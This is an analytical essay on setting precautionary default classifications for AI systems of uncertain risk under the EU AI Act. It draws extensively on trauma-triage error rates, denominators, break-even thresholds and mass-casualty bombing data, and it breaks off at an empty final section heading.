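# Setting precautionary defaults when an AI system's risk level is uncertain

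## The two errors in classifying risk, and what a default does

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence often sort systems by risk and put heavier duties on the higher classes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out the four levels in the European Union's 2024 act: a few bans, strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as CV-sorting software, lighter duties for limited risk, and little or nothing for the rest. Regulators often lack the information to classify a system when it first reaches users. The system's default is the status it has, with the duties that come with it, while its risk level is undecided. Every regime has a default, even if nobody chose one, because undecided systems carry no special duties where no rule covers them.

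A deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work) might license a general chatbot so that its staff can draft letters and summarise documents. Its personnel department might then start pasting in CVs and asking which five applicants look strongest, though the provider (the firm that develops or markets the system) never mentioned hiring. That use is fairly easy to classify, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put applicant-ranking tools in the high-risk class even where recruiters can override the ranking. The chatbot itself is harder to classify, because the provider has to assess its class before putting it on the market, when nobody has used it to rank applicants, and most customers may only ever use it for letters.

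### Why the class can be unknown

Sometimes a system's risk level is uncertain because facts are missing. Under the Commission's draft, a tool that evaluates candidates is high-risk if it appreciably influences the decision, for example by setting the shortlist. A tool that only converts file formats, or sorts degrees into standard categories, does preparatory work and can fall outside the class. The assistant's classification therefore depends on how recruiters use its answers, including whether they still read the other forty CVs. With time and money, somebody could gather the missing facts by comparing the rankings with the shortlists, or by feeding in pairs of CVs that differ only in the name at the top.

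Measuring a system does not help when the rule for classifying it is unsettled. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) starts from the view that users of a tool like Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT choose its specific use and so define the "intended purpose" on which its class depends. But it reads one paragraph of the draft guidelines as presuming that broadly marketed systems do have high-risk purposes. Whether the employer takes on a provider's duties depends on this question. If the provider's own materials already covered hiring, the assistant was high-risk when it arrived and the provider owed those duties. If they properly excluded hiring, the employer has changed the purpose and takes on the duties itself. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission notes in them that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

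Sometimes a party knows a system's purpose or role but keeps it vague so that stricter duties do not clearly apply. This is called strategic ambiguity. For example, the provider advertises the assistant for every team in the company without saying whether it is meant for recruitment, and the employer's records describe the ranking as "document support". A regulator who commissions a study of such a system pays for information that the deployer already has and could easily provide.

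An unclassifiable system here means one that the available evidence or rules do not place in a risk class. It may become classifiable later through a test, a ruling or a disclosure, depending on why it could not be classified. The effect of a strict default also depends on the cause. Heavy interim duties give a deployer that has been vague about its system a reason to disclose more, but they do not make a court rule sooner. An employer waiting for a ruling must carry those duties during a delay it cannot shorten. Real cases usually have more than one cause, which is partly why arguments about defaults keep returning to the same points.

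### Leaving the default, and the duties before then

The exit is the procedure and evidence by which a case leaves its default status. Under the Commission's draft, for example, a system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because the Commission would deem its purpose to include those uses. The provider can avoid this by describing the system's limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials, from the instructions to the sales brochures. A line in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the classification holds unless the provider proves otherwise. DLA Piper thinks it may set a high bar, since many providers openly market their products for human resources and recruitment. The concern about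 the burden is fair, though a provider that advertises its system for recruitment has a weak claim to be outside the high-risk class.

An exit from a default is less useful the longer it takes. A default with no exit is simply a classification, and a very long queue for the exit has much the same effect on a firm that cannot wait.

It also matters when the duties start. The employer could immediately begin logging every ranking, telling applicants about the assistant and having a person read each rejected CV, and applicants would be protected from that day. Other duties depend on a review, such as a requirement that an outside assessor approve the system. Until that review happens, either the employer has to stop using the rankings or applicants remain exposed to the risk. Two regimes can therefore both write "high-risk until shown otherwise" into law but differ on when protection begins.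 A law can also create a high-risk class before any duties apply to it. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules that cover hiring apply only from 2 December 2027.

### One screen, four error rates

Any default will misclassify some systems. Under-classification puts a high-risk system in too low a class, and over-classification puts a low-risk system in too high a class. Suppose a regulator must classify 1,000 systems, of which 50 are truly high-risk, and uses a quick screen to flag some of them for the stricter class.

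| | Truly high-risk | Truly low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The screen wrongly flags 190 systems, which is 20% of the 950 low-risk systems and 81% of the 235 flagged ones. It misses 5 systems, which is 10% of the 50 high-risk systems and 0.7% of the 765 it let through. These percentages are all correct, but different people need different ones. The maker of a low-risk system cares about its 20% chance of being flagged. A reviewer of the flagged files will find that 81% of them are low-risk, and will probably call the screen useless. For someone worried about harm, the relevant figure is the 10% of high-risk systems that the screen missed.

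An error target can be meaningless if it uses the wrong denominator. If a rule caps misses at 5% of unflagged systems, a regulator can comply by switching the screen off, because the regulator then misses 50 of 1,000 systems, or 5%. That figure is the base rate, the share of all systems that are high-risk, and doesn't depend on anyone's skill. If the base rate rises to 200 in 1,000 and the screen is as accurate as before, it still misses 10% of the high-risk systems and flags 20% of the low-risk ones. But false alarms fall from 81% to 47% of flagged systems, and misses rise from 0.7% to 3% of unflagged ones.

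Emergency medicine faces the same problem. Under-triage means giving a seriously injured patient too low a level of care, and over-triage means giving a lightly injured patient too high a level. The Cribari matrix, a common tool for measuring both, divides the number of under-triaged patients by everyone who did not get the full trauma team, and the number of over-triaged patients by everyone who did. In a 2016 letter, *Trauma undertriage and overtriage rates*, Peng and Xiang asked whether the field was using the wrong formulas. They proposed dividing under-triaged patients by all severely injured patients, and over-triaged patients by all patients without severe injuries.

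The two methods give very different rates for the same hospital. *Undertriage of major trauma patients at a university hospital* reports that the trauma team turned out for 85 of 95 severely injured patients and for 284 of 30,349 others. Under-triage is 10.5% and over-triage 0.9% by Peng and Xiang's formulas, but 0.03% and 77% by the matrix. *Under-Triage and Over-Triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients* (2022) gives the usual goals as no more than 5% under-triage and 25 to 35% over-triage. Judged against those goals, the hospital misses too many patients and hardly over-triages at all by Peng and Xiang's formulas, while by the matrix it misses almost nobody and calls the team far too often.

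A change of denominator can reverse a trend. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* compared old and new Swedish criteria for calling the full team. Under the old criteria, 50 severely injured patients went without the full team, and under the new criteria 39 did. Under-triage rose from 4.8% to 7.1% as a share of all patients without a full team, but fell from 53.8% to 49.4% as a share of the severely injured. Neither change was statistically significant, so the study does not show which criteria are better. But a reader who saw only the 4.8% figure would have thought the hospitals were meeting a 5% target under the old criteria, when more than half of the severely injured patients went without the full team. *Injury Severity Score Precision for Determining Undertriage in Trauma Consultation Patients* (Dunham, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports under-triage among the same 363 patients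 at an Ohio trauma centre as 64.2% by Peng's method and 21.7% by Cribari's. Another Swedish study, *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, reports its 47 missed patients as 11.2% or 28.8%, depending on the denominator.

*Calculating trauma triage precision* uses both conventions, dividing misses by the number of severely injured patients but false alarms by the number of patients for whom the team turned out. For the 1,000 AI systems, this method gives a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 81%, while the 2022 review's definitions would give 10% and 20%. The Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) adds another denominator. Under it, a hospital can divide the number of patients who met its activation criteria but got no team by the number of all patients who met them. This rate measures whether staff follow the criteria, so it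 can be zero even if the criteria overlook a whole kind of injury. Similarly, an AI regulator who counted only the systems that fit the written definition of high risk would miss any high-risk systems that the definition overlooks.

Peng and Xiang's rates are better than the old matrix formulas for setting a target on missed patients. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, a study of injured children, adopted their rates because critics had said the matrix understates misses where most injuries are minor. High-risk AI systems are probably a minority too, so the same objection applies. But the matrix's over-triage figure is useful because it measures the share of a hospital's trauma team activations that were unnecessary. It can also be more practical to calculate. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* studied a Norwegian hospital that treats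 about 3,400 people a year with only minor injuries. The researchers found that group too large and too hard to define to use as a denominator, so they divided by the number of patients who got a team.

AI regulators face a worse version of that difficulty, since nobody keeps a full list of harmless AI systems. Misses are even harder to count, because someone has to check the systems that passed. In the example, an auditor who draws 100 of the 765 unflagged systems at random has about an even chance of finding none of the five misses. A regulator may therefore report no known misses because it has done too little checking to find them.

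The count of misses also depends on what "truly high-risk" means. Dunham and colleagues looked at 1,031 patients who came in without a trauma team. By injury score alone, 21.1% were severely injured. The figure was 9.8% when counting only those who also died or had a long stay, and 1.5% when counting only those who died. For the hiring assistant, one could count as high-risk every system that ranks applicants, or only those whose rankings deny interviews to people who should have had them. A "5% target" for AI needs a stated denominator and a definition of what it counts.

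### The break-even probability

Deciding how many errors of each kind to accept requires judging how bad each kind is, which percentages don't measure. The screen in the example makes 195 mistakes, while a regulator who flags nothing makes only 50. Few people would prefer that regulator, because they think missing a high-risk system is worse than flagging a system needlessly.

Put a cost on each. Let *C*_over be the cost of treating a low-risk system as high-risk, *C*_under the cost of treating a high-risk system as low-risk, and *p* the probability that the system in question is high-risk. The strict treatment is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_over. The light treatment has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_under. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

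*p*\* = *C*_over / (*C*_over + *C*_under)

When the probability that a system is high-risk is above *p*\*, strict treatment has the lower expected loss. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, *p*\* is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A regulator who weighs the two errors this way should treat a system as high-risk even if it has a 95% chance of being harmless.

Medical statisticians set thresholds the same way. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* derives a threshold of 6% from the assumed harm of each kind of error. By the formula, this threshold implies that a miss is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. At that threshold, the model catches 98% of the true cases and correctly clears 61% of the others. A threshold of 31% produces the fewest total errors, but the model then catches only 88% of the true cases, while correctly clearing 85% of the others.

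If missing a high-risk system is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, flagging none of the 1,000 systems loses 1,000 units and flagging all of them loses 950. The two blanket defaults are almost equal because the 5% base rate is just above the break-even point of 4.8%. Small disagreements about either number would change which one is better, and much of the heated debate over defaults may come from cases like this. Using the screen reduces the loss to 290 units. A flagged system has a 19% chance of being high-risk, well above the break-even point, and an unflagged one has a 0.7% chance, well below it. Following the screen is better than either blanket default at any ratio between about 4 and 152, so a regulator who has some evidence can be quite unsure about the ratio and still know what to do.

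The cost of a false alarm, however, depends heavily on how long a harmless system takes to leave the strict status. Suppose each month in that status costs the system's provider one unit, and a miss costs 20 units as before. If the exit takes one month, *p*\* is 4.8%. If it takes a year, the false alarm costs 12 units and *p*\* rises to 37.5%. A regulator who wants to justify a cautious default at low probabilities therefore has good reason to fund a quick exit.

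The formula evaluates each system separately, so it ignores the limit on how much reviewers can examine. They have to open 235 files to find the 45 they are looking for, and review capacity, the number of cases that qualified people can examine properly in a given time, may run out well before the last file. Each extra flag then delays the examination of all the others or makes it less thorough. Reviewers may also become less attentive after a long run of false alarms, which hospitals call alarm fatigue.

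The calculation also takes *p* as given, but deployers can read the rule and change what they disclose. If vague descriptions earn light treatment, firms with something to hide will choose to be vague. If vague descriptions earn strict treatment, firms with harmless systems have a reason to explain themselves and avoid it, provided that doing so is easy enough. In both cases, the share of high-risk systems among the vague ones rises. Over time, this makes the assumption of low risk behind a light default less accurate and the assumption of high risk behind a strict default more accurate.

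## Trauma triage: accepted error rates and the rule for doubt

American trauma surgeons have published acceptable rates for both kinds of triage error since at least 2006. Injured patients, unlike AI deployers, do not study the rules and adapt to them, so trauma care is a fairly clean test of what an error target can achieve.

An ambulance crew at a road crash has a few minutes to choose between an ordinary hospital and a trauma centre, which keeps surgeons and other specialists ready for serious injuries. This choice is called field triage. Most of the hospital studies in the previous section measured the later decision of whether to call out the full trauma team once the patient arrives.

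*National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients*, by Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, cites a study of seriously injured adults treated at Level I trauma centres, the best-equipped kind. Their mortality was 20% lower in hospital and 25% lower after a year than that of similar patients treated at non-trauma hospitals. The benefit is less clear for older adults, since some studies found lower mortality and others found no effect. The guideline's expert panel still wants seriously injured older adults to go to trauma centres until there is better evidence, which is itself a cautious default.

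### How a crew chooses

The *2011 Guidelines for Field Triage of Injured Patients*, a pocket card, sets out the American procedure as it stood before the latest revision. The crew first checks consciousness, blood pressure and breathing, then looks for injuries such as paralysis, a broken pelvis or a stab wound to the chest. A patient who meets any of these criteria should go to the highest level of care in the region. If the patient meets none, the crew considers how the injury happened. Someone who fell more than 20 feet, or was in a crash that killed another person in the same passenger compartment, should go to a trauma centre, though not necessarily the top one. Finally, the crew considers pregnancy, blood thinners, older age and its own judgment. Patients flagged at this step should go to a trauma centre or a hospital that can examine them quickly and thoroughly.

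The card ends with a rule for any other patient the crew is unsure about: "When in doubt, transport to a trauma center." According to *Under-Triage and Over-Triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients*, this is the default because a severely injured patient in the wrong hospital is at greater risk of harm than a lightly injured one who uses a trauma centre's resources. The precaution can also end quickly, because doctors at the trauma centre examine the patient and stop the strict treatment if the injuries turn out to be minor.

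The rule applies to individual patients under ordinary conditions. Sasser, Hunt and colleagues write in *Guidelines for Field Triage of Injured Patients* that the 2011 scheme was not meant for disasters, when casualties may overwhelm hospitals. Where the scheme is uncertain or doesn't cover a case, they advise ambulance services to follow their own medical directors and protocols.

### The red and yellow boxes

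The panel redesigned the scheme in 2021, after ambulance staff and researchers found the four steps too complicated to use in the field. The new version has a red box of criteria for a high risk of serious injury, based on visible injuries, mental status and vital signs. A patient who meets any of them should go to the highest-level trauma center within reach. A yellow box lists criteria for moderate risk, based on how the injury happened and the crew's judgment. A patient who meets only yellow criteria should preferably go to a trauma center, but not necessarily the highest-level one.

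The yellow box is necessary because the red signs miss many seriously injured patients. Newgard and colleagues report that visible injuries and vital signs together identify fewer than half of them. In a pooled analysis of 17 studies, a systolic blood pressure below 90 caught 19% of seriously injured patients and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It caught 4 to 5% of seriously injured older adults. The guideline therefore uses a threshold of 110 for older adults, which catches 13 to 29% of those with serious injuries but also flags 7 to 17% of those without.

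The panel also changed its test for admitting a new criterion. In 2011 it looked for signs where at least 20% of the patients flagged were seriously injured. That share depends on the base rate of serious injury, so a sign could pass in one city and fail in another. The 2021 panel mainly used the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a sign is among seriously injured patients than among the rest, and wanted a ratio of at least 2. If 10% of patients are seriously injured, a sign with a ratio of 2 raises a patient's chance of serious injury from 10% to about 18%. An AI regulator choosing warning signs for risky systems would have the same reason to prefer the likelihood ratio, since it rarely knows what share of systems are risky.

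The panel put weak signs in a category called "EMS Judgment" (EMS stands for emergency medical services). The crew should consider, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, is more than 20 weeks pregnant or may be an abused child. Falls from standing height show why the panel did not make these signs automatic grounds for transport to a trauma centre. Such falls can kill older people, but they are so common that the likelihood ratio is only 1.2 to 1.9, and sending everyone who falls to a trauma centre would fill it with patients who have minor injuries. The panel kept the sign, added "with significant head impact" and left the decision to the crew. Studies of crews' judgment have had mixed results, and the panel thought it depended on training and experience.

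Keeping weak signs out of the automatic rules means missing more serious cases. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* examines the criteria for calling the trauma team, using data on 2,508 patients at a Norwegian hospital. One group of criteria, called patient factors, cannot trigger a call by itself. Under that rule, the criteria missed 44 of 384 severely injured patients, or 11.5%. If patient factors could trigger a call, the misses would fall to 11, or 2.9%, but the hospital would make 223 more unnecessary calls, about seven for each extra severely injured patient identified. Many people would accept that trade, but the new calls would come on top of 1,462 unnecessary calls under the existing rule.

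The redesign kept the rule for doubt but changed its wording. In the version for crews, the American College of Surgeons' *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients 2021*, the rule is "If concerned, take to a trauma center" and appears among the judgment criteria in the yellow box. Newgard and colleagues do not list the rewording among their changes, so it may be only a matter of style. Still, the meanings differ slightly. A crew can be in doubt simply because it knows very little, but it is usually concerned for a reason, such as a head injury in someone who takes blood thinners. A regulator borrowing the rule would have to choose whether to cover every AI system that nobody has examined, as "when in doubt" would, or only those with some sign of trouble, as "if concerned" would.

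### Where 5% and 35% come from

The American College of Surgeons, which publishes the standards for trauma centres, called for under-triage below 5% in its 2006 manual and accepted over-triage of 25 to 50% to achieve it. Its 2014 manual kept the 5% limit and lowered the accepted over-triage to between 25 and 35%. In *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center*, Davis, Dirks and colleagues (2017) looked into the basis for these numbers and found no study that validated either over-triage range. The College had supported the 2006 range with the phrase "it was generally agreed" and the 2014 range with "most agree".

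The Dutch Health Care Institute recommends a maximum of 10% under-triage, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*. Dutch and American experts can read the same medical literature, so the twofold difference between their limits probably reflects different judgments about what is tolerable or achievable.

The triage criteria have a firmer basis than the targets. The American College of Surgeons' *2021 Field Triage Guidelines* (2022) describes the updates of 1990, 1993 and 1999 as expert consensus and the 2006 revision as an evidence-based review. The panel that met in 2011 still relied on its members' opinions where research was lacking. Studies can measure how many seriously injured patients a blood pressure threshold catches. They can also show the consequences of accepting a given rate of missed patients, but they cannot settle which rate a society should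 accept.

Sasser and colleagues cite evidence that misses do harm. In a study of 11,398 severely injured adults in Ontario, the odds of death were 24% higher for those who first went to a non-trauma centre (95% interval 10 to 40%). This is a good reason to want fewer misses, but it does not show that 5% is the right number.

Over-triage also has costs, and the panel has been willing to accept some under-triage to reduce them. Sasser and colleagues describe a study that compared the 2006 criteria with the older ones in 11,892 patients at three Level I centres. The 2006 criteria would have sent 1,423 fewer patients to trauma centres and under-triaged 78. A separate analysis estimated that full use of the 2006 criteria would save the United States $568 million a year.

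Those figures imply a rough ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of an unnecessary trip. If the 78 were among the 1,423, each patient the new criteria no longer flagged had about a 5.5% chance of needing a trauma centre. By the break-even formula, the change was worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 17 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. The 20% threshold for new criteria in 2011, taken at face value, treats a miss as four times as bad. The panel's choices therefore suggest a ratio between 4 and 17. That range is inferred from what the panel did, and a single criterion's record is an imperfect guide to the patients whom no other criterion catches.

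Some over-triage has causes other than the criteria. In *The cost of overtriage* (2013), one of the studies in the 2022 review, Newgard and colleagues found that crews took 34.3% of patients who met none of the criteria to trauma centres. Tighter criteria would not prevent those trips.

### Performance against the targets

American trauma care's targets accept unnecessary trips in order to avoid missing severely injured patients, but crews still miss far more of these patients than the targets allow, leaving them in ordinary hospitals. Newgard and colleagues summarise the performance of field triage across all ages as 14 to 34% under-triage, which is roughly three to seven times the accepted limit, and 12 to 31% over-triage, which is within the limit.

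One remedy is to follow the criteria more strictly. The 2022 review reports a study that estimated the effect of doing so. As crews actually worked, under the 2006 criteria, under-triage was 33.8% and over-triage was 12.2%. If the 2011 criteria had been applied strictly to the same patients, under-triage would have fallen to 8.9% and over-triage would have risen to 64.2%, missing both targets.

The table converts those percentages into numbers of patients, on the assumption that 100 of every 1,000 injured people are severely injured. Its last column shows a system that exactly meets the 5% and 35% targets.

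| Per 1,000 injured patients | Crews' actual choices | Criteria applied strictly | Both targets just met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely injured, taken to a trauma centre | 66 | 91 | 95 |
| Severely injured, taken elsewhere | 34 | 9 | 5 |
| Others, taken to a trauma centre | 110 | 578 | 315 |
| All arrivals at trauma centres | 176 | 669 | 410 |

Applying the criteria strictly sends trauma centres 25 more severely injured patients and 468 more who are not severely injured, or about 19 unnecessary trips for each miss avoided. The centres then receive nearly four times as many people. Meeting both targets would require a more accurate test than the criteria, and the centres would still have to take more than twice as many patients as they do now. If the 35% is a share of arrivals, as some hospitals calculate it, the target is much harder still, because only about 51 other patients could arrive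 with the 95 who are severely injured.

Under-triage varies greatly with the patient's age. It reached 72% among older adults in one study in the 2022 review, and Newgard and colleagues report that half of seriously injured older adults in the United States are treated outside trauma centres. The average rate could meet the target even with one group served this badly, so a regulator with a single error rate for all AI systems would need to check it separately for each important kind of system.

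Slow adoption explains some of the misses. After the 2006 revision, only 17% of American states fully adopted the new scheme, while 61% used an older version or a different protocol. A study of six metropolitan regions found that the national scheme had dropped or never contained 36% of the criteria in use there.

The largest recent study found that the benefit of updated triage criteria can fade. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, followed 281,268 injured adults in Ontario from 2009 to 2020. The province, which has nine lead trauma hospitals for adults, adopted criteria based on the American 2011 scheme in 2015. Over the whole period, 63.5% of severely injured patients went first to a hospital that was not a trauma centre. After adjustment for the mix of patients, under-triage fell by 15.2% relative to its previous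 level when the new criteria came fully into force, then rose by 2.4% a year. Over-triage did not increase when under-triage fell.

The researchers suspect that training for the new criteria produced much of the improvement and that paramedics later drifted back to relying on their own impressions. They had no paramedic records to check this, and some patients probably made their own way to hospital. But the criteria stayed the same while the results got worse, so their wording is unlikely to be the main cause. Tillmann and colleagues recommend continuing audits and feedback to crews. A regulator who publishes a good classification rule for AI systems and then stops checking how reviewers apply it should expect results to worsen in a similar way.

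There is still little direct evidence on the 2021 version. The Ontario study ended in March 2020, before that version existed, though Tillmann and colleagues expect the new version's effects to fade in the same way. *Limitations of Blood Pressure Measurements in Pediatric Trauma Patients During Field Triage* compared the red criteria with measurements from injured children and found that the blood pressures and heart rates of severely injured children did not match the criteria. The study included few severely injured children, so its finding is more a reason to do a larger study than a conclusion about the criteria.

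When a severely injured patient is taken to the wrong hospital, the hospital can still correct the error by transferring them, but often doesn't. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* summarises research on more than 93,000 adults first seen at non-trauma centres between 2001 and 2005. Under-triage was 69% and over-triage 53%. The researchers calculated that getting under-triage below 5% would take five times as many transfers a year. They suggested that either doctors at these hospitals should learn to distinguish serious injuries more accurately or the College should change its benchmarks. In national data from 2019, 58% of severely injured adults at non-trauma or lower-level centres were never transferred, according to HealthDay's *Severely Injured Trauma Patients Are Undertriaged at Nontrauma Centers*.

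In a simulation with national data cited by Davis and colleagues, the top two levels of trauma centre would need 51% more capacity to take every under-triaged patient. The Ontario figures suggest a roughly similar shortfall. To meet a 5% target there, trauma centres would have had to take about 21,700 more severely injured patients over the 11 years. That would have added 40% to the 53,870 patients of all kinds they received, even with no extra patients with minor injuries.

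Performance is no better inside the trauma centres. Dunham and colleagues pooled seven studies of how hospitals call out their trauma teams and found that 52.2% of severely injured patients did not get the full team. None of the studies met the 5% goal. The Taipei study concludes that no inclusive trauma system in the world (one that gives most hospitals a role) meets the American or the Dutch limit while keeping over-triage acceptable.

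### Whether meeting the target saves lives

*The magic number* tested whether patients do better at trauma centres that keep under-triage below 5%. It covered 404,315 patients at 27 centres, 15 of which met that threshold. Mortality was 5.19% at those 15 centres and 5.20% at the other 12. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.33.

This is decent evidence against treating 5% as a critical threshold for a trauma centre. It is weaker evidence that under-triage is harmless, because the interval includes differences in the odds of death of up to 15% in one direction and 33% in the other. Every patient in the study was already at a trauma centre, so the comparison provides little evidence about patients whom crews took to ordinary hospitals, for whom the Ontario research found higher odds of death.

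Davis and colleagues found another reason why a centre can miss the target without obvious harm. In three years of records from a Level I centre in Fresno, California, staff followed the criteria for calling the team in 99% of cases. By the College's method, the centre still had 24% under-triage and 45% over-triage. The 1,256 "under-triaged" patients were classed as seriously injured but were mostly stable. About 4.5% of them died, compared with 32% of the severely injured patients who got the full team. Of the 58 who needed abdominal surgery, the reviewers found that three had their operations late without good reason.

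The problem is the Injury Severity Score, which is used afterwards to classify patients as severely injured. Doctors grade the damage to each region of the body, square the three highest grades and add the squares. A total of 16 or more counts as severe. The crew cannot know this score at the roadside, and it does not match the need for treatment very closely. In a 1990 study that Davis and colleagues cite, 28% of the patients who needed an intervention had a score below 15.

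The score can also be badly wrong when a patient dies early. In Fresno, the method counted 112 patients who died as over-triaged, and 100 of them had arrived dead or dying, so no one could complete their examinations. Their recorded injuries were too few to reach a score of 16, so the method counted the full team as unnecessary. Tillmann and colleagues avoid this by putting anyone who dies within 24 hours in the highest severity category.

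### What the targets presuppose

An error target is meaningful in trauma care, even if hospitals rarely meet it, because there are many similar cases, doctors can work out a severity score later, and the receiving hospital has room for the patients.

The Fresno centre saw 2,282 severely injured patients in three years, enough to measure a miss rate with some precision. An AI regulator may have similar numbers for common products such as hiring software, but not for the most capable AI models, of which a few companies release a handful each year. If a regulator classified 20 high-risk systems and missed none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, it would have to classify 59 high-risk systems without a miss, and by then the early ones might be obsolete. The systems would also have to resemble each other for the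 estimate to hold. Broken pelvises are much the same from one year to the next, while a software update can give an AI system new abilities or a customer can put it to a new use.

An AI regulator most clearly lacks a score that someone can calculate afterwards. It could count harmful incidents, but a dangerous system under strict safeguards may cause no harm and then look as if it never needed them. The Injury Severity Score avoids this problem because it records damage to the body whether or not the patient survives. A regulator would need an equivalent that measures the hazard itself. For hiring tools, it could use the shortlist comparisons and paired CVs described earlier, given money and access. For rare catastrophic risks, nobody may learn the true risk level until it is too late to be useful.

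A crew can follow the rule for doubt without knowing its error rate, as long as a trauma centre is near enough and has room. Newgard and colleagues report that 84 to 88% of Americans can reach a trauma centre of the top two levels within an hour, though the share is much lower by road alone. They let local services adapt the scheme to what is available. AI regulators have no comparable network of reviewers for doubtful cases, so they would have to build one or rely on duties that need no reviewer, such as keeping logs. If the rule also requires an outside assessment, the regulator needs to know how many assessments it can complete in a year before deciding how much doubt is enough to require one.

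## Mass casualties: when over-triage may cost lives

Trauma surgeons normally tolerate a good deal of over-triage because it mostly wastes money and staff time. After a bombing in a crowded building, however, it can endanger critically injured patients. *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (Frykberg, 2002) defines a mass casualty event as one with so many victims, or such severe injuries, that local medical resources cannot fully handle them. *Medical Response Planning and Triage for Mass Casualty Terrorist Bombings* (Herring and Herrmann, 2010) reports that in nearly all analyses only 10 to 20% of injured survivors are severely wounded. The others usually reach the hospital first. If staff send too many of them to the resuscitation rooms, there may be no surgeon free to treat a critical patient who arrives half an hour later.

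*How does casualty load affect trauma care in urban bombing incidents?* (2005), by Hirshberg, Scott and colleagues, estimates how much over-triage reduces a hospital's capacity to treat critical patients. The researchers built a computer model from the disaster plan of an American Level I trauma centre and simulated casualties using data on 223 patients from 22 bombings. In the simulation, critical patients got close to normal care at up to 4.6 arrivals an hour, and their care gradually got worse above that rate. Over-triage of 50% lowered the limit to 3.8 an hour, and 75% lowered it to 2.7.

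If those limits count only the truly critical patients, the hospital is also handling 3.8 over-triaged patients an hour at 50% over-triage and about 8 at 75%. Each takes up between a fifth and a quarter as much capacity as a critical patient. A hospital that receives three critical patients an hour can therefore treat all three properly at 50% over-triage, but not at 75%.

### Frykberg's ten bombings

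The main evidence that over-triage kills comes from published reports of terrorist bombings. Frykberg and Tepas (1988), in *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, reviewed 220 incidents and found a straight-line relationship between over-triage and critical mortality (the share of critically injured survivors who later die). Frykberg's 2002 analysis covered ten bombings or groups of bombings, in which over-triage ranged from 8% to 80% and critical mortality from 0% to 37%. The correlation between them was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

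For example, 112 people survived the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, 19 of them with critical injuries. Rescuers sent 96 people for immediate care, but 77 of them were not critically injured, an over-triage rate of 80%. Seven of the 19 critical patients (37%) died.

The table lists all ten cases. Its fourth column gives the share of non-critical survivors whom rescuers wrongly flagged, calculated with the other denominator from the first section.

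| Bombing | Critical patients / all survivors | Over-triage, as a share of those flagged | Non-critical survivors wrongly flagged | Deaths among critical patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guildford | 22 / 64 | 8% | 5% | 0 of 22 |
| Craigavon | 113 / 339 | 20% | 13% | 5 of 113 |
| Oklahoma City | 52 / 597 | 37% | 6% | 5 of 52 |
| Tower of London | 10 / 37 | 47% | 33% | 1 of 10 |
| Birmingham | 9 / 119 | 57% | 11% | 2 of 9 |
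| Bologna | 48 / 218 | 73% | 78% | 11 of 48 |
| Cu Chi, Vietnam | 3 / 34 | 75% | 29% | 1 of 3 |
| Buenos Aires | 14 / 200 | 77% | 25% | 4 of 14 |
| Old Bailey, London | 4 / 160 | 79% | 10% | 1 of 4 |
| Beirut | 19 / 112 | 80% | 83% | 7 of 19 |

The correlation of 0.92 depends partly on events with very few critical patients. Cu Chi had three and the Old Bailey had four, so a single death changes their mortality by 33 and 25 percentage points respectively. Frykberg's article also gives two different death counts for Cu Chi. The correlation uses one death, but in the text three of the evacuated patients died. If those three were the critical patients, the correlation drops to about 0.6. The article also gives over-triage in Buenos Aires as 56%, but its own counts, 47 of 61, make it 77%. Correcting that figure alone raises the correlation to 0.95.

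The choice of denominator matters even more, because the share of flagged people who are false alarms depends on how common critical injuries are. Rescuers wrongly flagged 15 people after the Old Bailey bomb and 29 at Craigavon, but the over-triage rates are 79% and 20% because the Old Bailey had four critical patients and Craigavon had 113. When over-triage is measured instead as the share of non-critical survivors wrongly flagged, its correlation with mortality is only 0.56, which is not statistically significant for ten cases. Much of the well-known linear relationship between over-triage and mortality may therefore reflect how rare critical injuries were in each bombing.

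Remoteness can also raise both figures at once. Frykberg points out that Beirut and Cu Chi had so little medical care nearby that rescuers had to evacuate everyone, usually over long distances. This made over-triage unavoidable and delayed treatment for critical patients. In Beirut, six of the seven initial survivors who later died had waited more than six hours for rescue and treatment, while only one of the 65 whom rescuers reached early died. Late rescue explains those deaths better than crowding does. But the correlation is 0.90 even without Beirut and Cu Chi, so remoteness cannot be the whole explanation.

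The data also provide little evidence about crowding. Frykberg counts patients as over-triaged if they had no critical injuries but rescuers assigned them to immediate care, hospital admission or evacuation. At Oklahoma City the 83 flagged patients were all the survivors whom hospitals admitted, and a person admitted with a broken leg does not necessarily take a surgeon away from anyone. The Craigavon figures combine 339 patients whom one hospital in Northern Ireland treated between 1972 and 1980, so most of them never competed with each other for a bed.

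### What the simulations add

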